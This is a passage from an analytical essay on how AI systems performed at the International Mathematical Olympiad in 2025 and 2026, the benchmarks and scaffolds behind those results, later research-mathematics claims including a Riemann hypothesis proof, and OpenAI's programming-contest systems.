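That description fits OpenAI's techniques better than its whole effort. The team had the olympiad in mind and tested the model on olympiad-style problems. Brown also wrote that the work involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data, which OpenAI intended to use for later models too. The model was still much less specialised than AlphaProof, which could only write proofs in Lean.

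Google was more open about aiming at the contest. It started from Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model that explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart list three additions:

- further reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving
- access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematical problems
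- general hints on how to approach IMO problems, which the team put into the model's instructions

They do not explain whether the model trained on the collection or could consult it during the exam. Consulting it would have been something like having an open book, which students are not allowed.

Luong and Lockhart name 35 leads and key contributors besides themselves, including Aja Huang, one of the main authors of the first AlphaGo paper, and several people who had built AlphaGeometry. They also thank 50 experts for supplying data and evaluations. OpenAI counted its team of three differently. That figure excludes the medallists it hired as markers and the people who ran its pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing systems, though Wei stressed that his group depended on those people.

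### Google's practice exams

Google's preparation included tests that imitated the olympiad. The team's paper, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes IMO-Bench, a suite of three benchmarks, and credits two of them with a "crucial role" in the gold medal.

The first, IMO-AnswerBench, has 400 olympiad problems with short answers. To stop models from relying on memory, the team reworded the problems, renamed points in diagrams, changed numbers or added irrelevant details. Every model did worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

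IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that need full proofs. Half of them form an advanced set modelled on five complete olympiads. Of these 30, IMO medallists wrote 18 from scratch, six are altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and six come unchanged from the 2025 US olympiad. The third benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, tests whether a model can mark proofs, using 1,000 attempted solutions that human experts have marked.

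Marking by experts is slow and expensive, so the team also built an automatic marker by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across the 170 internal systems the team developed on the way to the gold medal, the automatic marks had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' marks on the advanced set. With a marker that reliable, a developer can try many versions of a system and keep whatever raises the score.

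This preparation did not give the model any answers to the 2025 problems, but it was extensive and specific to the contest, and would count as what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". Students prepare in much the same way with mock exams, although the developers could also try out 170 versions of the model.

Google's gold-medal model scored 65.7% on the advanced proofs, while the best model from another company, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 23.3%. Google's model did almost as well on the newly written problems (61.1%) as on those from the US olympiad (69.0%), whereas Grok 4 Heavy fell from 76.2% on the US problems to 11.1% on the new ones. Grok returned no answer to three of the new problems, which counted as zeros, but these cannot account for most of the drop. Google's model could evidently do more than reproduce published solutions. Its lead over rivals is harder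 to interpret, because Google had used this test to guide its work and the other developers had never seen it.

### Whether the preparation made a difference

Vinay Ramasesh, a key contributor at Google, said that a Deep Think system without the olympiad material or instructions could reach the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. If so, Gemini did not need the collection of solutions or the hints to win gold. The Decoder gives no proofs or marks for that version, and Ramasesh does not seem to have removed the extra training on proofs, which may well have mattered more. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had already said that his company used no olympiad-specific context.

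Tests of models that were already on sale show how much Google and OpenAI had to improve on them to reach gold. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. For the 2025 IMO, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. Two human judges independently marked the chosen proof, and the researchers averaged the scores over four repetitions.

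Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models that existed before the contest, with 13.3 points out of 42. OpenAI's o3 scored 7.0 and Grok 4 scored 5.0. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few weeks after the contest, scored 16.0 at a cost of about $200 for 24 answers. A bronze medal required 19. These scores depended heavily on the tournament used to select proofs. One judge looked through some of the rejected proofs and estimated that the models would probably have scored below 10% without selection.

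The gold-medal models were therefore about 20 points ahead of anything the public could use. Preparation need not explain the whole gap, because those models also worked for much longer on each problem. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, investigated how far an ordinary model could get with a better scaffold and no further training. Their procedure works as follows:

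1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions stress rigour and tell it to report partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. With new instructions, the same model acts as a verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the problems, separating critical errors from gaps in the justification.
4. The model can check this list and delete any mistaken complaints.
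5. The model revises the solution, which then returns to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. If serious faults persist, it rejects the solution and can start again.

This helps partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) to reason about each request. Huang and Yang found that it nearly always reached this limit in the first step, before finishing the problem. Each later step gives it another 32,768 tokens.

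Repeated checking also catches more mistakes. If the verifier overlooked a particular error 30% of the time and each check were independent, it would miss the error in all five checks about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). The real figure would be higher, because a model probably tends to overlook the same errors each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also not an especially good grader. When Luong and colleagues asked it to sort proofs into four grades on IMO-GradingBench, it was right 44.3% of the time. But in the scaffold it mainly has to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than choosing the right grade.

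With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced solutions to problems 1 to 5. Grok 4 and GPT-5 later did the same, and all three failed on problem 6. In the first experiments, Huang and Yang had given Gemini hints to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They then removed the hints and still obtained solutions to both problems, using more computation.

This is weaker evidence than the companies' results in one respect, because Huang and Yang ran the system after the contest, judged the proofs themselves, and do not give the number of attempts each solution took. Epoch AI points out that nobody had registered the experiment in advance or independently verified it. MathArena later answered some of these doubts by running the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%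 with the scaffold and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human contestants.

With the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five olympiad problems as Google's gold-medal model, but it was still much weaker. When Luong and colleagues tested the scaffold on their advanced proofs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 17.6% to 24.8%, while the gold-medal model scored 65.7%. Google ran this comparison on its own test, which favours its own model, but a gap of 41 points is too large to dismiss.

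These results suggest that Google's hints and collection of solutions contributed little to its medal. Working longer and checking repeatedly were probably enough to solve these five problems, even with a publicly available model. Google's additional training apparently produced a system that was stronger, but on other problems.

### Five problems that were too easy and one that was too hard

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the contest, thinks it could hardly have distinguished between these systems. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the hardest olympiad problems at 50. The table lists these ratings alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro's average marks in MathArena's test, without Huang and Yang's scaffold.

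| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 7 | Each gold-medal model, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0 |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 only one was hard, and it was exceptionally hard. Chen rated its difficulty at 50, a rating he has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. He rated the other five problems 25 or less, and only one other IMO since 2000 has had at least five problems rated that low.

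AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five in the 2025 contest. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from that year's US olympiad. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a model that could solve problems rated up to 30 and one that could solve those up to 45 would both have scored 35 points.

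Burnham also read the solutions for signs of creativity and found that most of the problems can be solved with an obvious approach. Problem 3, for example, concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. Trying prime numbers is a natural first step, and it leads most of the way to the answer. But Problem 6 needed creativity, abstraction and a long proof, and neither model found even the right final answer.

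Burnham's argument about the level of difficulty is persuasive, but the result surprised him more than the title *We didn't learn much from the IMO* might suggest. Before the contest, in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, he gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3. In fairness, he had expected a typical problem 3, and this one was the easiest in a decade by the share of contestants who solved it. But he had also written that a silver or gold for a language model would mean that these models were getting better at proofs. They had improved faster than he expected, even if they had not reached a new level of difficulty.

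Human ratings are also an uncertain guide to which problems are hard for a model. The problem that Chen considered easiest was one of those that the publicly available models failed to solve. GPT-5 did best on it, with 2.3 points out of 7. On problem 2, none of the six models that MathArena tested averaged more than 0.3 points. The gold-medal models solved both problems completely.

### What made problem 1 hard for a model

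Problem 1 starts with a triangular array of points, with n points along each side and n at least 3. Together, n different lines must pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find every possible number of sunny lines.

The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large the triangle. The main step is to show that when n is 4 or more, at least one line must run along a side. The edge of the array has 3n − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is less than 3n − 3 when n is 4 or more.

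A line along a side of the triangle is not sunny, so removing it and the points on it doesn't change the number of sunny lines. This leaves n − 1 lines and a triangle with n − 1 points per side. The solver can repeat this until n is 3, when there are six points and three lines.

The points in that small triangle are (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). Three vertical lines cover them, and none is sunny. The lines x = 1, y = 1 and y = x also cover them, and only y = x is sunny. The lines y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 cover them too, and all three are sunny. Adding lines back along a side turns each solution into one for a larger triangle.

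The last case to rule out is two sunny lines and one that is not sunny. If the third line runs along a side, the three points it misses form a smaller triangle with sides parallel to the original's. No sunny line can pass through two of these points, so two sunny lines cannot cover all three. If the third line does not run along a side, it is parallel to a side and misses all three points on it. A sunny line can cover only one of those points, so two sunny lines are not enough.

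A person can see at a glance that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, and Chen's solution covers this reduction in a sentence. Burnham found that both gold-medal models used paragraphs of algebra for it, which he attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. He guesses that they just needed more thinking time to work around this. Huang and Yang's results fit his guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the problem when they told it to use induction, and with more computation it could solve it without the hint.

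Readers' judgments of the proofs varied. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader called OpenAI's approach to problem 1 very human and Google's less intuitive but neater. The reader briefly wondered whether Google's model had been trained on an equivalent problem, but had no evidence of this.

### What the medals did show

Burnham concedes that the models were impressively reliable. Each submitted one solution per problem, and its solutions to five of them had no logical gaps. A system that writes a flawless proof on 70% of attempts has only a 17% chance of five in a row (0.7⁵), and it would need about 87% per problem for an even chance. Part of this reliability presumably came from comparing many attempts before submitting one, which requires a system to recognise a sound proof without Lean to check it. Burnham thinks this ability could matter well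 beyond mathematics, in any field where people can recognise good work but no program can verify it.

The developers make a similar case for the result. Wei told Scientific American that his team chose proofs because they are hard but experts can usually agree on whether one is correct, which is less true of poetry. The team hoped that methods for judging and improving proofs would carry over to other long tasks without a single right answer. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had already used, or planned to use, all the main techniques in other systems.

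At the time this was mostly a promise, as the new methods were not in GPT-5 and OpenAI expected to need some time to build them into its products. Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problem. OpenAI's proofs read like someone muttering through an informal talk, and Davis and Marcus thought this was so unlike normal chatbot prose that the system might not be a standard language model. Wei said the team simply had not spent much effort on making the output readable. Brown added that the team could have used ChatGPT to tidy up the proofs but decided to publish the originals.

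The version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers in August 2025 was weaker than the one that had won gold, scoring 37.6% on the advanced proofs of IMO-Bench compared with 65.7%. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, an outside assessment of the public version commissioned by Google, found that the model could be a helpful research assistant and had become better at using background knowledge and making precise calculations, but showed limited creativity.

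The OpenAI team did not claim that olympiad gold amounted to research ability. Wei estimated that a research result takes a mathematician about 1,500 hours, compared with an hour and a half for an olympiad problem. Brown had been sending each new reasoning model's attempts at one hard problem to a mathematics professor at Stanford. The gold-medal model also failed to solve the problem, but it identified its attempt as unsuccessful.

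### What the companies did not disclose

Neither announcement gave the cost of the result, the amount of computation or the number of attempts behind each proof. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about the parallel part of OpenAI's system, Brown said the team probably could not go into much detail. OpenAI described its training data only in general terms. Google did not publish its hints or its collection of solutions, and its announcement does not mention what its model wrote for problem 6.

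These details affect any comparison with students. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, pointed out that students would also do much better if they could work on each problem as a team, or if their leader could suggest promising approaches. A computer can in effect have both advantages and still finish within the time limit. Tao added that a team could withdraw after doing badly without anyone finding out. He declined to comment on any AI result at the olympiad unless the developer had disclosed its method beforehand.

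## After the gold medals: perfect scores and research mathematics

In July 2025 only two companies had announced a language model that could win olympiad gold, and the public could use neither model. A year later, anyone could pay a few dollars to use a model that solved the whole olympiad paper. By November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The ability clearly lasted and spread, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the olympiad work.

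### Two official perfect scores

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) puts the gold medal cutoff at 29 of 42 points. The cutoff was 35 the year before, so contestants probably found the 2026 paper harder. Only seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies then announced perfect scores. Huawei used its AI assistant, Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0.

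Companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to answer within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for marking. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2025, when it arranged its own marking.

The perfect scores from Xiaohongshu and Huawei each reflect a model and its scaffold together. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family, which suggests that a fairly small model achieved the result. But according to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, the olympiad system was different from the model Xiaohongshu released in August. The company's AI lab took a branch of that model and built a harness around it, which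 generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, an unsigned summary of Huawei's announcement, likewise describes an "agent system" that draws on one of Huawei's open models.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced an official result for 2026. They may not have entered, or may have entered and not disclosed their results. Terence Tao warned in 2025 that outsiders cannot distinguish these two cases.

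### The same problems on released models

Several people tried the 2026 problems on models already on sale. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave them to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. GMA News reports that all four scored 42.

In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a more careful test. The model wrote four independent solutions to each of six problems, without tools or a harness. Three other models, two of them Anthropic's own, compared each solution with a marking guide, and a solution passed only if all three judged it correct. All 24 solutions passed. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each full marks.

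Twenty-four correct proofs in a row are much better evidence of reliability than one perfect paper. A model that succeeded on 88% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right (0.88²⁴). Opus 5 had a generous limit of 256,000 tokens per solution, about eight times what Gemini 2.5 Pro could use for each request in 2025. One attempt still ran out of tokens, and Anthropic repeated it at a lower effort setting. But Opus 5 needed no scaffold like Huang and Yang's.

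Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, looked for the cheapest possible gold. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives these results:

| Model | Score out of 42 | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
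| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

The 12-cent gold is weaker than it sounds. Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem, whereas a student sits the paper once. The prices also leave out the other attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash fully solved only three problems. AI graders gave it another nine points in partial credit, which put it one point above the gold boundary, so slightly stricter grading would have made this a silver.

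The scores also depend on who runs the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 when Das ran the test and 35 when Cline did. Cline had to fix faults in its own software during testing, and warns that small changes to the instructions can shift the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score for about three dollars is better supported, since Cline refers to other groups that got the same result. In MathArena's 2025 test, GPT-5 averaged 16 points at about $50 per set of answers, though part of that price came from MathArena's method of choosing among many proofs. The rise from 16 points to 42 is harder to explain away, especially since the paper GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on had a lower gold boundary.

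Olympiad gold therefore passed the fifth check, at least for general models. The tests cannot establish how much olympiad material went into training those models. Cline writes that DeepSeek did not train V4 Flash specifically for olympiads, but the only support Cline gives is that it used the ordinary public version, and developers can train an ordinary public version on olympiad problems too.

### From olympiad proofs to doctoral exercises

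Full marks had become so common that the olympiad could no longer separate the leading models. Google had already been testing its systems on harder material. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports results for a January 2026 version of Deep Think, the Gemini mode Google used to win its gold medal. This version scored about 90% on the advanced olympiad proofs of IMO-Bench, where the gold-medal system had scored 65.7%, and about 38% on FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of doctoral-level exercises.

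More test-time compute raised scores on both tests, though less steadily on the doctoral exercises, where the score jumped from zero to 30%, fell, and then rose again. The gap between 90% and 38% doesn't measure how far olympiads are from research, because Google wrote both tests and had used the olympiad one to prepare for the gold medal.

There are also reasons to expect a real gap. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that contest problems can be solved with a limited set of known techniques, whereas in research nobody knows in advance which techniques will help. Models' ability also seemed to him to vary by field. He said they were better than he was at proving inequalities, where a program can test examples, but they mostly handled requests for proofs in algebraic geometry by looking for something similar in the literature and adding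 a step or two.

Google built a research agent, Aletheia, to deal with some of these difficulties. A generator based on Deep Think writes a candidate solution in ordinary language, and a verifier checks it for flaws. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia outputs the solution. If it finds small flaws, a reviser corrects them and returns the solution to the verifier. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts over. Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces invented citations, and it can report that it has failed. Luong and Mirrokni highlight this last feature because it saves researchers the effort of reading and checking false proofs.

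Aletheia scored about 46% on the doctoral exercises. It also slightly beat Deep Think's best olympiad score while using less computation, so the checking did more than add thinking time.

### Seven hundred open problems

The larger trial used problems that nobody was known to have solved. Google's team ran Aletheia on 700 questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, drawn from a database that the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps. Aletheia solved four of them, about 0.6%, autonomously.

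The team also graded its results for significance on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 2 means publishable quality, level 3 a major advance and level 4 a landmark breakthrough. The team rated three of the four Erdős solutions at level 0 and the other at level 1. People and AI together then generalised the level 1 result, and the team rated that generalisation at level 2.

Aletheia did better elsewhere. It produced a whole level 2 paper without human intervention, calculating eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Besides the generalisation, it contributed to three other level 2 papers with human authors. In February 2026 the team rated none of Aletheia's results at level 3 or 4.

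Some problems stay open only because few people have worked on them, and Litt judged that the ones AI had solved by January were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem. If he is right, the Erdős trial went roughly as one would expect if a very good olympiad solver worked through a long list and solved the few problems within reach. That is still useful, because no mathematician would spend months trying 700 problems to find four they could solve.

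A second Google project had experts direct Deep Think on 18 research problems, mostly in computer science. In one, the model found a three-item counterexample to a 2015 conjecture about handling streams of data. The experts also learned to ask for a proof and a refutation in the same request, because a model asked only for a proof tends to lean towards finding one. People chose the problems, steered the attempts and checked the answers, so the results are stronger evidence that the model is a good assistant than that it can do research independently.

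### Tests made from research mathematics

Google chose the problems in these trials and graded its own successes. A group of prominent mathematicians organised First Proof partly because they distrusted how AI companies used advanced mathematics to advertise their products. Scientific American called First Proof the best test yet of AI's mathematical ability and gave the models a C for the first official round. It concluded that they were becoming useful but deeply flawed research assistants.

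Scores on research questions with short answers are much higher. ArXivMath, which MathArena maintains, draws new questions each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on the 49 questions from June 2026 without tools, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions are too recent to have leaked into Opus 5's training. But a model can get the right answer by calculating a few cases and spotting a pattern, which would earn almost nothing in an olympiad. Mathematicians also have to decide what to ask, which ArXivMath doesn't test because its questions come from existing papers.

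Solving open problems avoids both objections but introduces another, because developers can choose which results to publish. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. It had used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 500 problems at $2,000 each to get ten solutions, each solution would have cost $100,000.

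FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September, fixes its list of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as 68 significant Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them, which should keep out questions that are open only through neglect. Each problem is written in Lean, and a system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget, so a developer cannot raise its score with unlimited attempts. The drawback is that the benchmark also tests fluency in Lean, and a system that found a good argument in English would get no credit until it had formalised it.

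### Campaigns at famous problems

Meanwhile, the most prominent results came from problems that people had chosen for their fame. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the run of successes from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved an Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a proposed test for whether one polynomial transformation can be undone by another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a colleague had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. Fable 5 was a released model that Cline had also tried on the olympiad.

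In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. This was clearly a campaign, since OpenAI had a team working on the problem and, according to Williams's newsletter, spent millions. The prize money could hardly have been the attraction at that level of spending.

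Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were pursuing the same target. According to Willison, they had been working on related problems for almost a year with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. After hearing that rumours of their progress had reached OpenAI, they contacted the company and learned that its team was using a similar approach. Buckmaster published a complaint about what followed. In November the pair announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

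In October, OpenAI published 706 results in a single release. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. This widely used assumption in computer science held that every method of solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially more time as the problem gets larger.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from one well-understood family, every input where the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann proposed that this real part is always exactly 1/2.

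The zeros matter because they determine how accurately a smooth formula can count the prime numbers. If no zero has a real part above θ, the formula's error in counting the primes up to x is roughly x to the power θ. For primes up to a trillion, the error is around a billion if θ = 3/4 and around a million if θ = 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved first, is the weaker statement that θ is some fixed number below 1. Human experts had worked through the argument by mid-October, when one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

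On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, writing, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He published the 17-million-line proof in Lean. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still had to compare the theorem in the code with Riemann's hypothesis. That is far less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis is short.

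Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary sense. Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version, which Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* passed 250,000 pages and which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because solving them should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. The proof may contain such ideas, but mathematicians will have to find them. For now, they know only that the answer most of them expected is correct.

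Someone at Anthropic had deliberately set Claude to work on the problem at least three months before the proof. In August the company had published a related result about the zeta function, which it described as an unintended byproduct of asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge was one of two company mathematicians who examined that result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it a major advance on the distribution of primes that brought the hypothesis no closer.

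The proof differs in kind from Opus 5's olympiad score, which needed one set of instructions and no mathematician, because Alpöge took part in it. He is a professional in the field, had worked with these models for at least a year, and had access to Anthropic's research. An ordinary subscriber might have made no progress with the same model. But Williams estimates that 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so AI must have done most of the work.

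Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2022 forecast about olympiad gold had come out ahead, thought the Riemann hypothesis result more informative than the earlier ones. He argued, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that a sceptic could say AI had solved whichever other famous problems turned out to be easy for it, but that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the one to watch. I think that answers the worry about selection for this problem, which is the hardest and best-known case. We still don't know how many attempts at other problems failed.

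Ordinary mathematical work changed over the same months. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to disclose AI use, but a sixfold increase in four months is hard to explain by disclosure alone.

### How much the olympiad work contributed

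The link is clearest at Google. Thang Luong led its 2025 olympiad team and the later research effort, and he and Mirrokni say Aletheia runs on the successor to the gold-medal system. Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who built the AlphaGeometry systems, and Dawsen Hwang, who worked on Google's practice exams, co-wrote the Aletheia paper. Aletheia's cycle of checking and revision also resembles Huang and Yang's scaffold. The evidence lacks a comparison with a version of Aletheia whose underlying model had no olympiad training.

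It is a reasonable guess that OpenAI reused its gold-medal techniques in Astra. In 2025 Noam Brown talked about reusing them, but that plan does not establish what went into a model a year later.

Anthropic was not one of the two companies that announced gold medals in 2025, although it had tested earlier Claude models on the US olympiad. A publicised olympiad campaign was therefore probably not essential for reaching the Riemann hypothesis. Training on mathematics that a computer or an expert can check may well have been essential, but a company can do that without entering a contest.

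### Mathematics and software

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Software is a good place to look for transfer, because tests can check a program much as Lean checks a proof. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a general index of ability and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software score of 164 was behind Fable 5.1's 167.

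So leading in mathematics did not mean leading in software. A three-point gap is meaningful on this scale, since the whole advance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was four points on the general index. In May, Epoch AI had found the reverse pattern across most generations of Claude, which did better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores would predict. The shortfall in mathematics seemed to be narrowing, and was within a point for two recent models.

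Differences of this size are consistent with a broad ability that each developer has pushed further in some areas than in others. Even Astra's weaker score, in software, matched Fable 5.1's general score. The mathematics index was also a poor guide to who would solve the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with Claude proved it two months after Astra set its record.

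## Programming contests, with and without special preparation

Programming contests fall between olympiad mathematics and ordinary software work, because contestants have to invent a method and then write a program that carries it out. They also offer something close to a controlled comparison between more and less special preparation. OpenAI built a system specially for one contest in 2024. It later tried the same problems with a newer model and far less contest-specific software, and published both scores.

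### How the contests work

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, they have five hours to solve three problems, each worth up to 100 points. Contestants submit programs, which the organisers' computer runs on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Each problem has several subtasks, which differ in the inputs the program must handle. A slow program might pass a subtask with lists of 100 numbers but run out of time on one with lists of 100,000. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

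In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three students share one computer for five hours and get credit for a program only if it passes every hidden test. The organisers rank teams by problems solved, then by time, adding 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves. At the World Finals, the top four teams win gold medals.

As with formal proofs, a computer can check the answers, so old contest problems suit reinforcement learning.

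### A system built for one contest

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the system that the company entered in the 2024 IOI. OpenAI started from its reasoning model o1 and gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. A team of eight, including Alexander Wei, then designed a strategy for using the 50 submissions:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
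2. Have the model write code that generates random test inputs, and more code that checks whether those inputs obey the subtask's rules. Keep 256 inputs that pass most of the checks.
3. Run the programs on these inputs and group together those that always give the same outputs.
4. Score each program with a learned estimate of its quality, and penalise it for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the public examples. Rank the groups by average score, and lower a group's rank each time it supplies a submission.
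5. Submit the best candidates for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. When a program passes a subtask, use its outputs to rule out candidates for any larger subtask that includes it.

The grouping keeps the system from submitting several programs that behave alike. The team set the penalty sizes by simulating the contest on problems from earlier years.

At the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the strategy had failed to select them. The higher score is not comparable with a student's, because with that many submissions the contest's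 hidden tests identify the best programs.

### The same problems without the strategy

OpenAI later ran o3, its next reasoning model, on the same six problems. This time the model received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold, within the normal submission limit. The contest took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI also searched the data to check whether it contained the problems.

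o3 had learned to do for itself part of what the o1-ioi team had designed by hand. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that simply tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the real tests but easy to get right, so o3 could compare the two programs' answers on small inputs. OpenAI reports that this habit emerged from reinforcement learning.

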